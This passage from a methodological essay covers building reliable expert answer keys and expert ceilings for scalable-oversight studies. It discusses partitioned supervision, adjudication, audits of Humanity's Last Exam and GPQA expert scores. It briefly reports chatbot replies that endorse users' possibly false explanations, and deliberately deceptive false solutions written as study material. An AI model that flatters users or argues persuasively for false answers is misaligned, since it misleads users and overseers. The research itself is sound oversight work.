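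The validators also had the harder job of making false solutions convincing. The researchers wanted errors subtle enough to deceive a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the internet. A language model wrote the first drafts, and the validators changed 165 of the 198. In the coding pilots described earlier, many of the false arguments were too poor to fool anyone. Experts can write better ones, but a study that needs such arguments must budget for writing them as well as for the answer key.

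### Specialists who can only rule out an answer

Some questions require more knowledge than any one person has. A patient's symptoms might come from the heart, the lungs, the nerves or the gut, and a cardiologist may be certain that the heart is fine without knowing what is wrong. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy mostly from answers like this, which only rule something out.

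Each question has K options, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask only whether the option in that specialist's field is right. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the answer. If the specialist says no, the researchers know only that this option is wrong, and they check whether the model chose it.

Let A be the model's accuracy and q the rate at which it chooses the ruled-out option. The model is wrong on a share 1 − A of the questions, and each time it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. Since the researchers picked the specialist at random, the ruled-out option is the one the model chose with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

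q = (1 − A) / (K − 1), and so A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

With four options and q = 0.1, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. To see why, imagine 1,000 questions on which a specialist has ruled out one option. The model chooses that option 100 times. For every mistake that the researchers catch this way, there should be two more on wrong options that they did not ask about. That makes 300 mistakes and 700 right answers. (Yin and colleagues count how often the model avoids the ruled-out option instead, which gives the same result.)

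The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. Picking specialists at random guarantees this only if all of them are available and answer correctly. Suppose lung specialists are hard to hire, and the model's mistakes are mostly false diagnoses of lung disease. The ruled-out option might then match the model's mistake one time in six instead of one in three. If so, q would fall to 0.05 and the estimate would rise to 85%, although the model is still right only 70% of the time. Specialists' errors lower the estimate. If each wrongly says no to 10% of the cases that do belong to their field, it falls from 70% to about 64%.

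Ruling out one option also provides much less information than giving the answer. In the 70% example, the estimate would have a standard error of about 4.6 points with 100 full answers and 9 points with 100 ruled-out options. Matching the precision of the full answers would take about 390 ruled-out options. The number needed rises steeply with more options and a weaker model. With 16 options and a model that is right 20% of the time, it takes about 71 ruled-out options to match one full answer.

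Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing question sets, including GPQA, medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, and Japanese financial reports sorted by industry. On the medical abstracts, the ruled-out options gave an average estimate of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from full answers. However, they generated the replies from the answer keys instead of asking specialists, so each simulated specialist was always right. The experiments support the mathematics, but a study with real specialists would still have to measure how reliably they can rule out options.

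The method is also of limited use in a study where judges accept or reject individual AI answers. If the model answers 100 questions and chooses the ruled-out option on ten, the researchers know those ten answers are wrong. About 20 of the other 90 are also wrong, but nobody knows which, so the researchers can't score a judge's decision to accept any one of the 90. Asking all four specialists about every question would complete the answer key, at up to four times the cost, and would reveal a conflict whenever two of them said yes. Neither approach helps when all four options belong to the same field, as with four possible products of one reaction.

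### How to recruit experts for hard questions

To match experts to questions, researchers should first label each question with the narrowest field whose members would normally know the answer, and then look for people in those fields. The adipic acid report needs someone who works with oxidation reactions, and a chemist who studies polymers might do no better than a biochemist. Job titles can hide a loose match. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) reports ratings by "domain experts" of AI-written literature reviews on 30 topics. According to an appendix, they were two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist, with experience in AI and in assessing academic surveys. All three rated every topic, including the nine outside computer science, and they did not have to verify every technical claim. Their expertise may be enough to judge how well a review is organised, but not whether its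 claims are true.

In very narrow fields, the people who wrote the questions may be the only ones who know whom to ask. Abouzaid and colleagues asked the mathematicians who contributed problems to suggest referees for the AI systems' solutions. After several rounds of invitations, they had three referees for each of the ten problems. A question's author might suggest friends or people with the same blind spots. The risk was smaller here because the referees were mainly grading solutions by AI systems, which the organisers had disguised with names such as Ocelot and Badger. Researchers who need referees to check an author's own answer should ask the author for a long list and choose from it themselves.

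Letting experts choose their own questions is easier, but it biases the sample. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), four doctoral students picked problems they felt familiar with from pools of about 1,000 each. They wrote about 138 reviews and gave the top mark for clarity and completeness more than 90% of the time. People tend to pick problems they can understand, so the problems that nobody picked may well be less clear. Assigning questions and letting experts decline them is better.

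Even experts whose specialty closely matches the questions may not answer them well. In SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, virologists answered only questions tailored to what they said were their strongest areas, and averaged 22.1%. The questions may have been very hard, but a team could not tell that from the virologists' own account of their expertise.

The supervised screening test suggested earlier should therefore use questions whose answers are certain, and include some answers with planted errors. If the test had 20 items and a pass mark of 16, about 96% of candidates who are right 90% of the time would pass, and about 12% of those who are right 65% of the time. With ten items and a pass mark of eight, about 26% of the weaker candidates would pass.

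Every question should also have an "outside my field" option, and choosing it should not reduce the expert's pay. The doctoral students who reviewed problems for *ResearchMath-14K* received $26 per review and could choose their problems. If researchers instead assign the questions and pay only for completed reviews, an expert who honestly declines earns less than one who bluffs. Paying by the hour avoids this. If every expert declines a question, the researchers should drop it and report how many they dropped, because the remaining questions will be easier than those in the field as a whole.

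Estimates of how long a check takes differ greatly, mainly because experts have been asked to do such different things.

| Work | Time or pay |
|---|---|
| Writing a GPQA question | About 30 minutes, at almost $100 an hour |
| Answering one as an expert | About 15 minutes, at the same rate |
| Answering one as a non-expert | 37 minutes on average |
| Reviewing a submission to Humanity's Last Exam | 3 to 5 minutes |
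| Answering a hard medical question and assessing an AI answer to it, for Recchia and colleagues | Median of 29 minutes |
| Reviewing the statement of a research mathematics problem | $26 per review |

For an answer key, half an hour per answer for each expert seems a reasonable starting point. Two experts checking 100 answers would then need 100 hours, which would cost $10,000 at GPQA's rate. A pilot with five or ten answers would show whether half an hour is enough. Long proofs need more time. In the second First Proof batch, each of the 39 AI solutions received at least two reports, so the 30 referees wrote at least 78 in total. They did most of the work at a two-day meeting at Harvard.

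Wrong answers can take up much of this time, because an expert may have to follow a long argument to find where it fails. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how the organisers of First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, addressed this through scoring. An incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or admittedly partial one received zero for correctness. A study of judges needs some wrong answers, but it can limit their length and leave out rambling ones that would fool nobody.

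Finally, researchers need more experts than the minimum, because some will decline questions or drop out. If each expert declines 20% of the questions and the key requires two verdicts on each, two experts will be enough for only 64% of the questions. Three will be enough for 90%, and four for 97%. *RMA* (2026), a study of AI systems that attempt research mathematics, assigned each problem to at least three mathematicians in its area. It may be cheaper to start with two experts and keep the others in reserve for the questions that need them.

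Statistics can help decide which questions get the reserve expert hours. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) presents a method that uses patterns in the responses to a question set to flag suspect questions for expert review. Across nine widely used sets, up to 84% of the flagged questions had problems. That figure does not show how many faulty questions the method missed, so some of the reserve hours should go to a random sample of unflagged questions.

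## Turning expert judgements into an answer key

Researchers need a rule for turning experts' verdicts into labels. Suppose two chemists check the same 100 AI answers. Each judges 90 of them correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 82 answers, including one on which both are wrong, and disagree on the other 18.

If a third, equally good chemist settles the 18 disagreements, about 16 of them will be labelled correctly, and the key will have about 97 correct labels. Having all three chemists judge every answer and taking the majority verdict would give the same accuracy but require 300 verdicts instead of 218. Either way, the answer that the first two chemists both misjudged keeps its wrong label.

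Additional experts help much less when each of them is often wrong. The specialists who checked hidden claims for *DeepFact* were right about 61% of the time. The majority verdict of three such specialists would be right about 66% of the time, and less often if they tended to make the same mistakes.

### Votes, discussion and adjudication

A majority vote gives every verdict the same weight, which is a problem when one expert has noticed something the others missed. Suppose three chemists check ChatGPT's reply about adipic acid, and only one notices that the peroxide runs out. A majority vote would label the reply correct. Under *adjudication*, a further expert or a fixed rule settles the disagreement. An adjudicator who reads the dissenting chemist's calculation can confirm it in a minute. Many errors in AI answers are probably hard to find but easy to confirm once pointed out, so adjudication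 seems the better default.

Discussion could have the same effect, since the other two chemists would presumably change their minds when they saw the calculation. But people may also defer to whoever has the best reputation, which was a poor guide to accuracy in the workshops described earlier. If experts talk before recording their verdicts, the researchers also cannot tell whether two people found a mistake or one found it and the other agreed without finding it.

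Recchia and colleagues used adjudication for Python650, the programming set in *FindTheFlaws*. Two programmers checked each proposed solution. A programmer who accepted a solution had to supply four test cases that it passes, and one who rejected it had to supply a case that it fails. A university lecturer with a PhD in computer science made the final decision on the 32 problems where the programmers disagreed with each other or both disagreed with the researchers' original label. Asking for a failing test case is a good idea because anyone can run the program on it to check the objection.

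Adjudicators can have preferences about whom to believe. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed to know which of 237 AI solutions to physics questions contained errors. Physicists annotated 174 of the solutions, and two AI models separately annotated and argued about all of them. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing whether a label came from the physicists or the models. Hiding the source was sensible, but the lead author's decision still became the label for 42 solutions. These included 16 of the 24 that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, so the key for that group is largely one person's opinion.

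The physics study provides another reason to hide the official answer from experts until they have given a verdict. Yeadon and colleagues asked AI models to look for errors in the same physics solutions, sometimes with a reference answer that the instructions described as correct. In one test, the researchers used solutions with wrong final answers and presented each wrong answer as the correct one. Seven models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. Human experts may resist this better, but a tired expert could easily make the same mistake.

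For most studies, it is reasonable to have two experts independently record a verdict and a reason. If they disagree, they exchange reasons and may change their verdicts, and the researchers keep both the original and revised verdicts. If they still disagree, a third expert reads both reasons without knowing who wrote them, then picks a label or declares the answer undecidable. The third expert should also check a random tenth of the answers on which the first two agreed, because no other step looks for mistakes they share. Researchers should settle this procedure before they collect data from the judges.

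### Dropping the disputed questions

Researchers can drop the questions that experts disagree on instead of settling the disagreements. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but inflates the experts' scores, as it did for GPQA Diamond. The effect can be large, as it was for Adversarial MedQA, another set in *FindTheFlaws*.

Recchia and colleagues took 319 questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions with five options each. They chose questions that were hard for a version of GPT-4, which had answered 255 of them wrongly according to MedQA's key. One clinician answered all 319, and one of nine others gave a second answer to each. The clinicians could search the internet and read GPT-4's long answer, but did not see the key. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes on each question.

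Even so, each clinician matched the key only 51% to 59% of the time. The researchers set aside 97 questions as unreliable because neither of the two clinicians chose the official answer. They could not tell which of these were just difficult, which had a wrong key, and which reflected differences between British and American practice. The clinicians had mostly trained in Britain, while MedQA's questions assume American standards. GPT-4's arguments may also have misled some clinicians, and the first clinician matched the key more often after learning how poorly the model did.

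A clinician wrote each official answer, so the researchers suggest treating it as a third opinion. A question stayed in the set if at least one of the two new clinicians agreed with its author. The match rates imply that both agreed with the author on 116 of the 222 remaining questions and only one did on the other 106. One of the three clinicians therefore disagreed on nearly half of the "reliable" questions, and requiring all three to agree would have left barely a third of the original set.

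Dropping the 97 questions also makes the clinicians look much more accurate, because the researchers removed every question on which neither clinician had matched the key. The first clinician matched the key on 52% of all 319 questions but on 75% of the remaining 222, and the pool's rate rose from 54% to 77%. Measuring an expert ceiling for these questions would require new clinicians, and even they would score higher than on a fresh sample of equally hard medical questions.

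Agreement also leaves some bad questions in, such as the flawed GPQA question on quantum computing. A post by the NYU team behind GPQA puts the share of sound questions in GPQA Diamond between 74% and 100%, and the team guesses that it is near the top of that range. The later check for *FindTheFlaws* marked 3.5% of the questions as unreliable, which is consistent with that guess.

A better approach is to keep the disputed questions in the published set, label them as disputed, and report the judges' results with and without them. A format may well matter most for the chemistry answers that two chemists disagree about. Readers should also know if a format helps historians only on the undisputed answers.

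### Labelling the answer or its steps

A study that asks judges only whether an answer is right needs one label per answer. To check the judges' reasons too, researchers need to know where the error is, which experts find much harder to agree on.

In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators independently read the same 18 solutions, each written in numbered steps. Any two of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on which step contained the first error only 43% of the time, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as agreement.

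The annotators disagreed most about steps in which a model tried out an approach and then abandoned it. Yeadon and colleagues therefore defined the first error as the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Trying an approach and abandoning it is not an error, but a false statement made along the way is. A plausible claim without a proof is not an error either. In the pilot, annotators also rated each solution's coherence, but the researchers dropped this question because 92% of the ratings were the same.

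Recchia and colleagues went further in CELS and labelled every sentence. Two AI models wrote the set's 452 arguments about 113 questions in contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each model argued for both possible answers to each question, so half of the arguments defend the inferior answer. Two reviewers read each surgery or Lojban argument and three lawyers read each legal one, marking any sentence that was illogical, untrue, misleading or otherwise seriously wrong. A sentence counted as correct if nobody marked it, ambiguous if one reviewer did, and flawed if at least two did.

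| Field | Reviewers | Sentences | Correct | Ambiguous | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | 3 | 268 | 44% | 17% | 39% |
| Evidence law | 3 | 254 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| Lojban | 2 | 1,938 | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| Surgery | 2 | 2,383 | 55% | 20% | 25% |

The same labels mean different things with two reviewers and with three. Suppose each reviewer independently marks 80% of flawed sentences and 10% of sound ones. Two reviewers would label 64% of the flawed sentences as flawed, while three would label 90%. But two reviewers would label 81% of the sound sentences as correct, while three would label only 73%. Part of any difference between law and surgery in the table could therefore come from the number of reviewers.

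An ambiguous label can also mean that the experts disagree about the rules of their field. One Lojban reviewer objected that neither option was grammatical in 18 of the 48 Lojban questions. The other, who had chaired the committee that defines the language, replied that Lojban speakers disagree about whether breaking the relevant rule makes a sentence ungrammatical. This reviewer also said the official answers were still clearly better. A third reviewer could have broken the tie without resolving the disagreement about the rule. The researchers flagged these questions and let users of the question set decide whether to include them.

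Sentence labels also reveal bad arguments for true conclusions. In Python650, AI-written arguments supported the right verdict on each of the 648 programs, yet the programmers found problems in 323 of those arguments. In these 323 cases, a judge would be right to accept the verdict but wrong to accept every sentence of the argument. In a study of debate or numbered steps, the researchers should decide in advance whether to score judgements of the verdict or of the individual sentences.

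For most comparisons of experts and novices, it should be enough to label each final answer and record a short written reason for each wrong one. Researchers can then count a judge's explanation as right if it describes the same problem, even if it places the problem one step too early.

### How wrong is Humanity's Last Exam?

Several teams have audited the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam, which reviewers had checked only briefly, and reached very different figures.

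The best-known audit comes from FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research. The company used human review and AI analysis to compare the text-only chemistry and biology questions with the published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers to be incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In response, the organisers reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health. Phan and colleagues report a disagreement rate of 18% for these questions and 15.4% for the whole public set. They add that the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as disputed.

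For *HLE-Verified*, reviewers went through all 2,500 questions and passed only 668 unchanged. They revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions before collecting the solutions for their study, and found that the official answers to 16 were wrong or physically impossible.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence contradicts the answer | 29% |
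| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts dispute the answer | 18% |
| The same review | The same | A single expert disputes it | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole public set | Experts dispute the answer | 15% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Physics needing several steps | The answer is wrong or unphysical | 16% |
| *HLE-Verified* | All 2,500 | The question did not pass unchanged | 73% |

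The audits cover different subjects, but how each defines a problem seems to matter more. One question that FutureHouse criticised asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that only a few atoms of it have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases omit it. The question's author could reply that oganesson belongs to the same column of the periodic table and that nothing is rarer than a few atoms. An audit that checks whether the literature contradicts the answer will count this question as a problem, while one that lets authors respond to objections, as the organisers' did, might not.

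The organisers had some interest in a low figure, and FutureHouse was promoting research tools that had helped to find the errors. But their figures could differ by 11 points without either having been careless, since letting one dissenting expert decide closes most of that gap.

The 73% from *HLE-Verified* is not an error rate. Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation of an answer, which does not affect scoring. Many of the 689 uncertain questions may be sound, but they are in engineering, the humanities and other fields where the reviewers lacked the expertise to decide.

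The model scores in *HLE-Verified* allow a better estimate. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by 29.9 points on the text-only questions whose wording or official answer the reviewers had revised, and by 7.8 points across all text-only questions. If its accuracy on the unrevised questions stayed the same, the revised ones must make up about 26% of that set. The scores of most other models imply nearly the same share.

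Counting flawed questions as well as faulty answers also brings the physics figure to about this level. Besides finding the 16 faulty answers, Yeadon and colleagues dropped 11 questions that were ill-posed or had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one depended on whether a material's fatigue life is defined as ending at one million or ten million cycles, both standard choices. At most two questions are in both groups, so 25 to 27 of the 99 had a problem.

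These audits therefore agree more than they appear to. Roughly one official answer in six seems to be wrong, and roughly one question in four has a fault in its answer or its wording. The one-in-six figure is imprecise, because 16 wrong answers out of 99 is compatible with a true rate from 10% to 25%.

Auditors make mistakes too, but few audits measure how many. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) does so while examining whether sets of images that AI models get wrong contain unusually many wrong labels. The researchers mixed in images whose labels they knew to be right or wrong. Their annotator never objected to a right label but missed 29% of the wrong ones. If an auditor with that miss rate finds wrong labels on 20% of a set, the true share is about 20 / 0.71, or 28%. However, the 29% comes from only 14 images, so the true miss rate could be between about 12% and 55%.

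Corrections can also introduce mistakes. The reviewers for *HLE-Verified* compared official answers with repeated attempts by several AI models, and used extreme disagreement as a warning sign. Human experts made the final decisions, but if the models' consensus sometimes swayed them, the revised key would contain some of the models' errors. Those errors would raise the models' scores, so the higher scores alone are not good evidence that the revisions are right.

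### What a wrong key does to the comparison

A key with random mistakes makes experts and novices look more alike. Let a be a judge's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. For a yes-or-no judgement, the judge matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

With e = 0.1, an expert who is right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A novice who is right 60% of the time scores 58%. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 24. In general, the gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e, so it would be about 19 points with 18% wrong labels and 15 points with 25%. (A wrong official answer does not always produce a wrong label. If the official answer and the AI's answer are wrong in different ways, the key still correctly marks the AI's answer as wrong.)

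The smaller gap is harder to detect. With 10% of the labels wrong, the researchers would need about 85% more judgements to measure it with the same statistical certainty. Improving the key may well be cheaper than recruiting judges to make those extra judgements.

If researchers know e, they can undo the damage by calculating (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). For the expert this gives (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 90%. The formula assumes that right and wrong AI answers are equally likely to get a wrong label, which may be unrealistic if key-makers overlook errors more often than they imagine them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, allow the two rates to differ. Let θ be the true share of AI answers that are right, s the share of right answers that the key-makers accept, and α the share of wrong answers that they accept. The key then labels a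 share

r = sθ + α(1 − θ)

of the answers as right, and the true share is θ = (r − α) / (s − α).

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the experts who make the answer key accept 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. They label 76 + 4 = 80 answers as right. That total is correct, but eight of the labels are wrong, four in each direction. A perfect judge would reject only 16 of the 20 answers that the key marks as wrong, because the other four are actually right. A study using this key would report that the judge rejects 80% of wrong answers, when the true figure is 100%.

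To estimate s and α, researchers need some answers whose correctness they know. Choi and colleagues note that if nobody knows the key-makers' error rates, one verdict per answer is generally not enough to recover the truth. Researchers would then need repeated verdicts, adjudication or additional assumptions.

According to the NYU post, a question set with many mistakes can still be used to compare models, as long as they score well below the share of sound questions. That seems right for ranking models of very different ability. It is less reassuring for comparing experts and novices, because the mistakes shrink the measured gap between them at every level of accuracy, and the researchers want to know the size of that gap.

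### When the experts share the key's mistakes

The analysis so far assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated to errors in the answer key. That is reasonable for the historian, who makes mistakes because they don't know chemistry, but doubtful for expert judges who learned from the same textbooks as the experts who wrote the key.

In a hypothetical set of 100 answers, the key labels ten wrongly, the expert judges get ten wrong, and the novices get 40 wrong. If all the mistakes are unrelated, the experts and the key will both be wrong on one answer. If the experts share more of the key's mistakes, their scores against the key go up.

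| Mistakes the experts share with the key | Experts' measured accuracy | Novices' measured accuracy | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 82% | 58% | 24 points |
| 4 of 10 | 88% | 58% | 30 points |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 58% | 42 points |

The true gap is 30 points in every row. When the experts share four mistakes with the key, the two biases happen to cancel. When they share more, the measured gap overstates the value of expertise. Researchers who don't know the overlap cannot tell whether the measured gap is too large or too small.

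Medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades, because they often have to judge a new test against an older, imperfect one. In a worked example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of true cases appears to detect 96% when its errors are moderately correlated with the reference test's. In simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* that compared two tests against an imperfect reference, the estimated difference between the tests was badly off only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. Scoring expert and novice judges against an expert key is much the same kind of comparison.

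Statistical corrections are of limited help here. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* found that the usual methods all performed poorly in simulations with correlated errors. The formulas in the previous section would also fail because they treat errors as uncorrelated.

The bias can also favour novices. Suppose the key-makers read the AI's answer before giving their verdicts, as the clinicians did for Adversarial MedQA, and some of them accept its mistakes. Novices who believe everything the AI tells them will then agree with the key on those mistakes, and their overreliance will look like good judgement. A format that made the AI's answers more persuasive would appear to help novices.

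The best protection against shared mistakes is to include some answers whose labels do not depend on expert opinion, such as correct solutions in which the researchers have planted an error. If the experts lead the novices by 25 points on those answers and by 40 points on the rest, a likely explanation is that the expert judges made the same mistakes as the experts who wrote the answer key. The planted errors might also be easier for novices to spot, so the researchers should try to make both sets equally difficult.

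### When there is nothing to check the experts against

Some questions are matters of judgement, because nobody can plant an error or look up the truth. One is whether a chatbot's reply endorses a user's explanation of events or only comforts them. Suppose a user says that a friend cancelled dinner because she doesn't respect them. Replying that this must have hurt comforts the user, while replying that the friend clearly doesn't respect them also endorses the user's explanation, which may be false.

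In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people notice certain behaviours in AI replies. They collected replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. Two annotators recruited from a university counselling programme rated 60 replies for nine behaviours, including three kinds of endorsement. The researchers counted an endorsement as present only if both annotators marked it, and as absent only if neither did. They then had about three American adults, recruited online, rate each reply and took the majority verdict.

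The lay majority caught 18 of the 30 endorsements that both annotators had marked, or 60%. With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. When both annotators had found no endorsement, the majority agreed 86% of the time.

The annotators did not agree closely on endorsement. Their agreement was 0.40, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 on whether a reply soothed the user. Such disagreement is not unusual. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, cites disagreement between experts of up to 25% in some medical research and about 30% in interpreting satellite images. Individual lay raters were far less consistent, with a reliability of 0.08 on a similar scale.

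The answer key also left out every case on which the annotators disagreed, so the remaining cases are probably the clearest examples of endorsement and its absence. The lay raters missed 40% of even these cases, which strengthens the finding if the annotators are right. But the study cannot show how lay raters would compare with a single trained annotator on a typical reply.

*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (2026), a review of AI systems that look for infection at the roots of teeth, distinguishes three properties of a reference: independence from the evidence under test, accuracy, and whether it measures what people care about. None of these guarantees the others. An expert's reading of an X-ray is an adequate reference for testing the claim that a system finds dark patches on X-rays, but not the claim that it finds infection. The annotators'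 verdicts are a reasonable reference for whether a reply fits the researchers' description of endorsement, but they do not show that the reply did any harm, which Chi and colleagues did not measure. Agreeing with the user is sometimes the right response, because sometimes the friend really is disrespectful.

Saying that lay raters often disagree with trained ones about endorsement would therefore be fairer than saying they get it wrong. The annotators' own labels can't serve as a comparison, but a third person from the counselling programme could rate the same replies. If that person caught 27 of the 30 endorsements, the training would seem to teach something that the lay raters lack. If that person caught only 19, the lay majority, with 18, would seem to do about as well as a trained rater.

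## Using expert accuracy as a ceiling

The third annotator's score would be an expert ceiling, because this person has the same training as the experts who wrote the key but did not help to write it. With such a ceiling, researchers can calculate how much of the experts' advantage a format gives to novices. The *share of the gap closed* is

share = (novices with the format − novices without it) / (experts − novices without it).

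Suppose historians judge ChatGPT's chemistry answers correctly 55% of the time when they see bare answers and 67% when they see numbered steps. If chemists are right 85% of the time, that 12-point gain closes 40% of the 30-point gap between historians and chemists. If chemists are right only 75% of the time, the same gain closes 60% of a 20-point gap. The historians did equally well in both cases, so recruiting less accurate chemists makes the numbered steps look more effective.

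The share is also much less precise than the accuracies used to calculate it. With 400 judgements from historians in each format and 200 from chemists, all independent, the 95% interval would run from about 21% to 59% in the first case and from about 29% to 91% in the second. If the experts barely outperform the novices, the share is close to meaningless. Researchers should always report the three accuracies alongside the share.

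In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants closed 18 points of the 33-point gap between their unaided score and the expert figure on the exam questions, or 55%. But the expert figure was for a committee, while the participants worked alone.

### Which experts set the ceiling

Suppose three chemists are right 68%, 75% and 82% of the time. Their average accuracy is 75%, but if their mistakes are unrelated, their majority vote is right 85% of the time. The same three people can therefore produce either of the ceilings in the first example, depending on whether we use their average or their majority vote. The table below adds three more ceilings, using invented figures for the chemists' accuracy when they have numbered steps and when they have unlimited time.

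| Ceiling | Chemists' accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Average chemist | 75% | 60% |
| Average chemist who also sees numbered steps | 80% | 48% |
| Best of the three chemists | 82% | 44% |
| Majority vote of the three | 85% | 40% |
| Average chemist with unlimited time | 92% | 32% |

For most studies, the best ceiling seems to be the average accuracy of experts working alone under the same conditions as the novices. A majority vote of experts is a fair ceiling only for a majority vote of novices, because voting by itself raises accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public questions from GPQA Diamond. Individuals were right 38.3% of the time, and majority votes of three were right 44.3%.

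The expert with the highest score may have been lucky. If ten chemists who are all right 75% of the time each judge 40 answers, the top scorer will get about 85%, so a ceiling based on the top scorer's accuracy needs to be measured again on new answers.

Testing experts on the same format as the novices shows how far behind the novices remain when everyone has the same help. However, a format that makes experts less accurate lowers this ceiling. If the numbered steps lowered the average chemist's accuracy to 70%, the historians would appear to have closed 80% of the gap. It is therefore safer to report this ceiling as a second figure than as the main one. Giving experts unlimited time shows how many of the answers a person in the field could settle at all.

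*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets an unusually demanding ceiling. It uses eight research tasks to test how well AI models choose machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model or human being tested only describes the experiments, and a separate AI model writes and runs the code, so coding skill matters less. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as the expert baseline. They paid each expert to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand and write a short literature review. The experts had the same computing budget and time limit as the models, and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments.

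One of their measures has the same form as the share of the gap closed. They rescale the final results on each task so that a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1. A model halfway between them scores 0.5. However, the weak solution takes no skill, whereas a sandwiching study would set 0 at the accuracy of real novices.

This comparison favours the humans, because it sets their best attempt against the average of a model's six attempts. It also raises the expert baseline on tasks that more people attempted, since the best of four equally skilled experts will usually beat the best of two. These choices suit a test of whether models outperform experts, because they make a positive result more convincing. Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, still beat the expert baseline.

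In a study of experts and novices, either both groups should get the paid preparation or neither should. If only the experts got it, part of the measured gap would come from the preparation. A historian who spent 16 hours reading about oxidation reactions, for example, might well come across the four-to-one ratio.

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure compares how much computing time the model and the expert need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Researchers could compare judges similarly by measuring how many minutes a historian with numbered steps needs to match the accuracy a chemist reaches in ten. This would show whether a format makes novices as accurate as experts but four times slower. It would not work for answers that a historian could not judge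 correctly in any amount of time.

### Questions kept because experts got them right

The ceiling can also be too high because of how researchers chose the questions. Suppose two experts each answer 1,000 questions, and each is right on a random 70% of them. If the researchers keep only the questions that both got right, about 490 remain, and the two experts have a perfect score on them. Two new experts of the same ability would still score 70%. Real questions differ in difficulty, so the new experts would probably score somewhat above 70%, but well below 100%.

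The GPQA team selected the 198 Diamond questions in roughly this way, keeping those on which both experts eventually agreed with the question's author and at least two of the three non-experts were wrong. LabIndex, a site that tracks AI test results, puts the original experts' accuracy at 81.3% on these questions and 65% on the full set. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the selection more strictly, as the questions that both experts answered correctly, which would make their score 100%. The reported score is presumably lower because some experts first gave a wrong answer and then accepted the author's.

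Some sources cite another expert score for Diamond, 69.7%. The documentation of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests for AI models, credits it to the GPQA paper, but it seems to come from OpenAI. OpenAI says in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of the model o1, that it recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

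| Experts | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPQA experts | All 546 | 65% |
| The same, counting mistakes they admitted as agreement | All 546 | 74% |
| Original GPQA experts | 198 in Diamond | 81.3% |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | 198 in Diamond | 69.7% |

Readers can easily take the expert score from the wrong row. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, for example, gives 65% as the experts' score on the 198 Diamond questions. The choice of expert score also affected OpenAI's well-known claim that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on Diamond. With a single attempt at each question, o1 scored 77.3%, above the score of OpenAI's own experts but below that of the original experts.

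The accuracy of OpenAI's experts is the better ceiling in principle, because the GPQA team did not use their answers to choose the questions. Question selection probably explains much of the difference of almost 12 points, but it may not be the only cause. OpenAI described its experts only as having PhDs. They would also have scored lower if they worked outside their specialities or spent less time on each question than the original experts.

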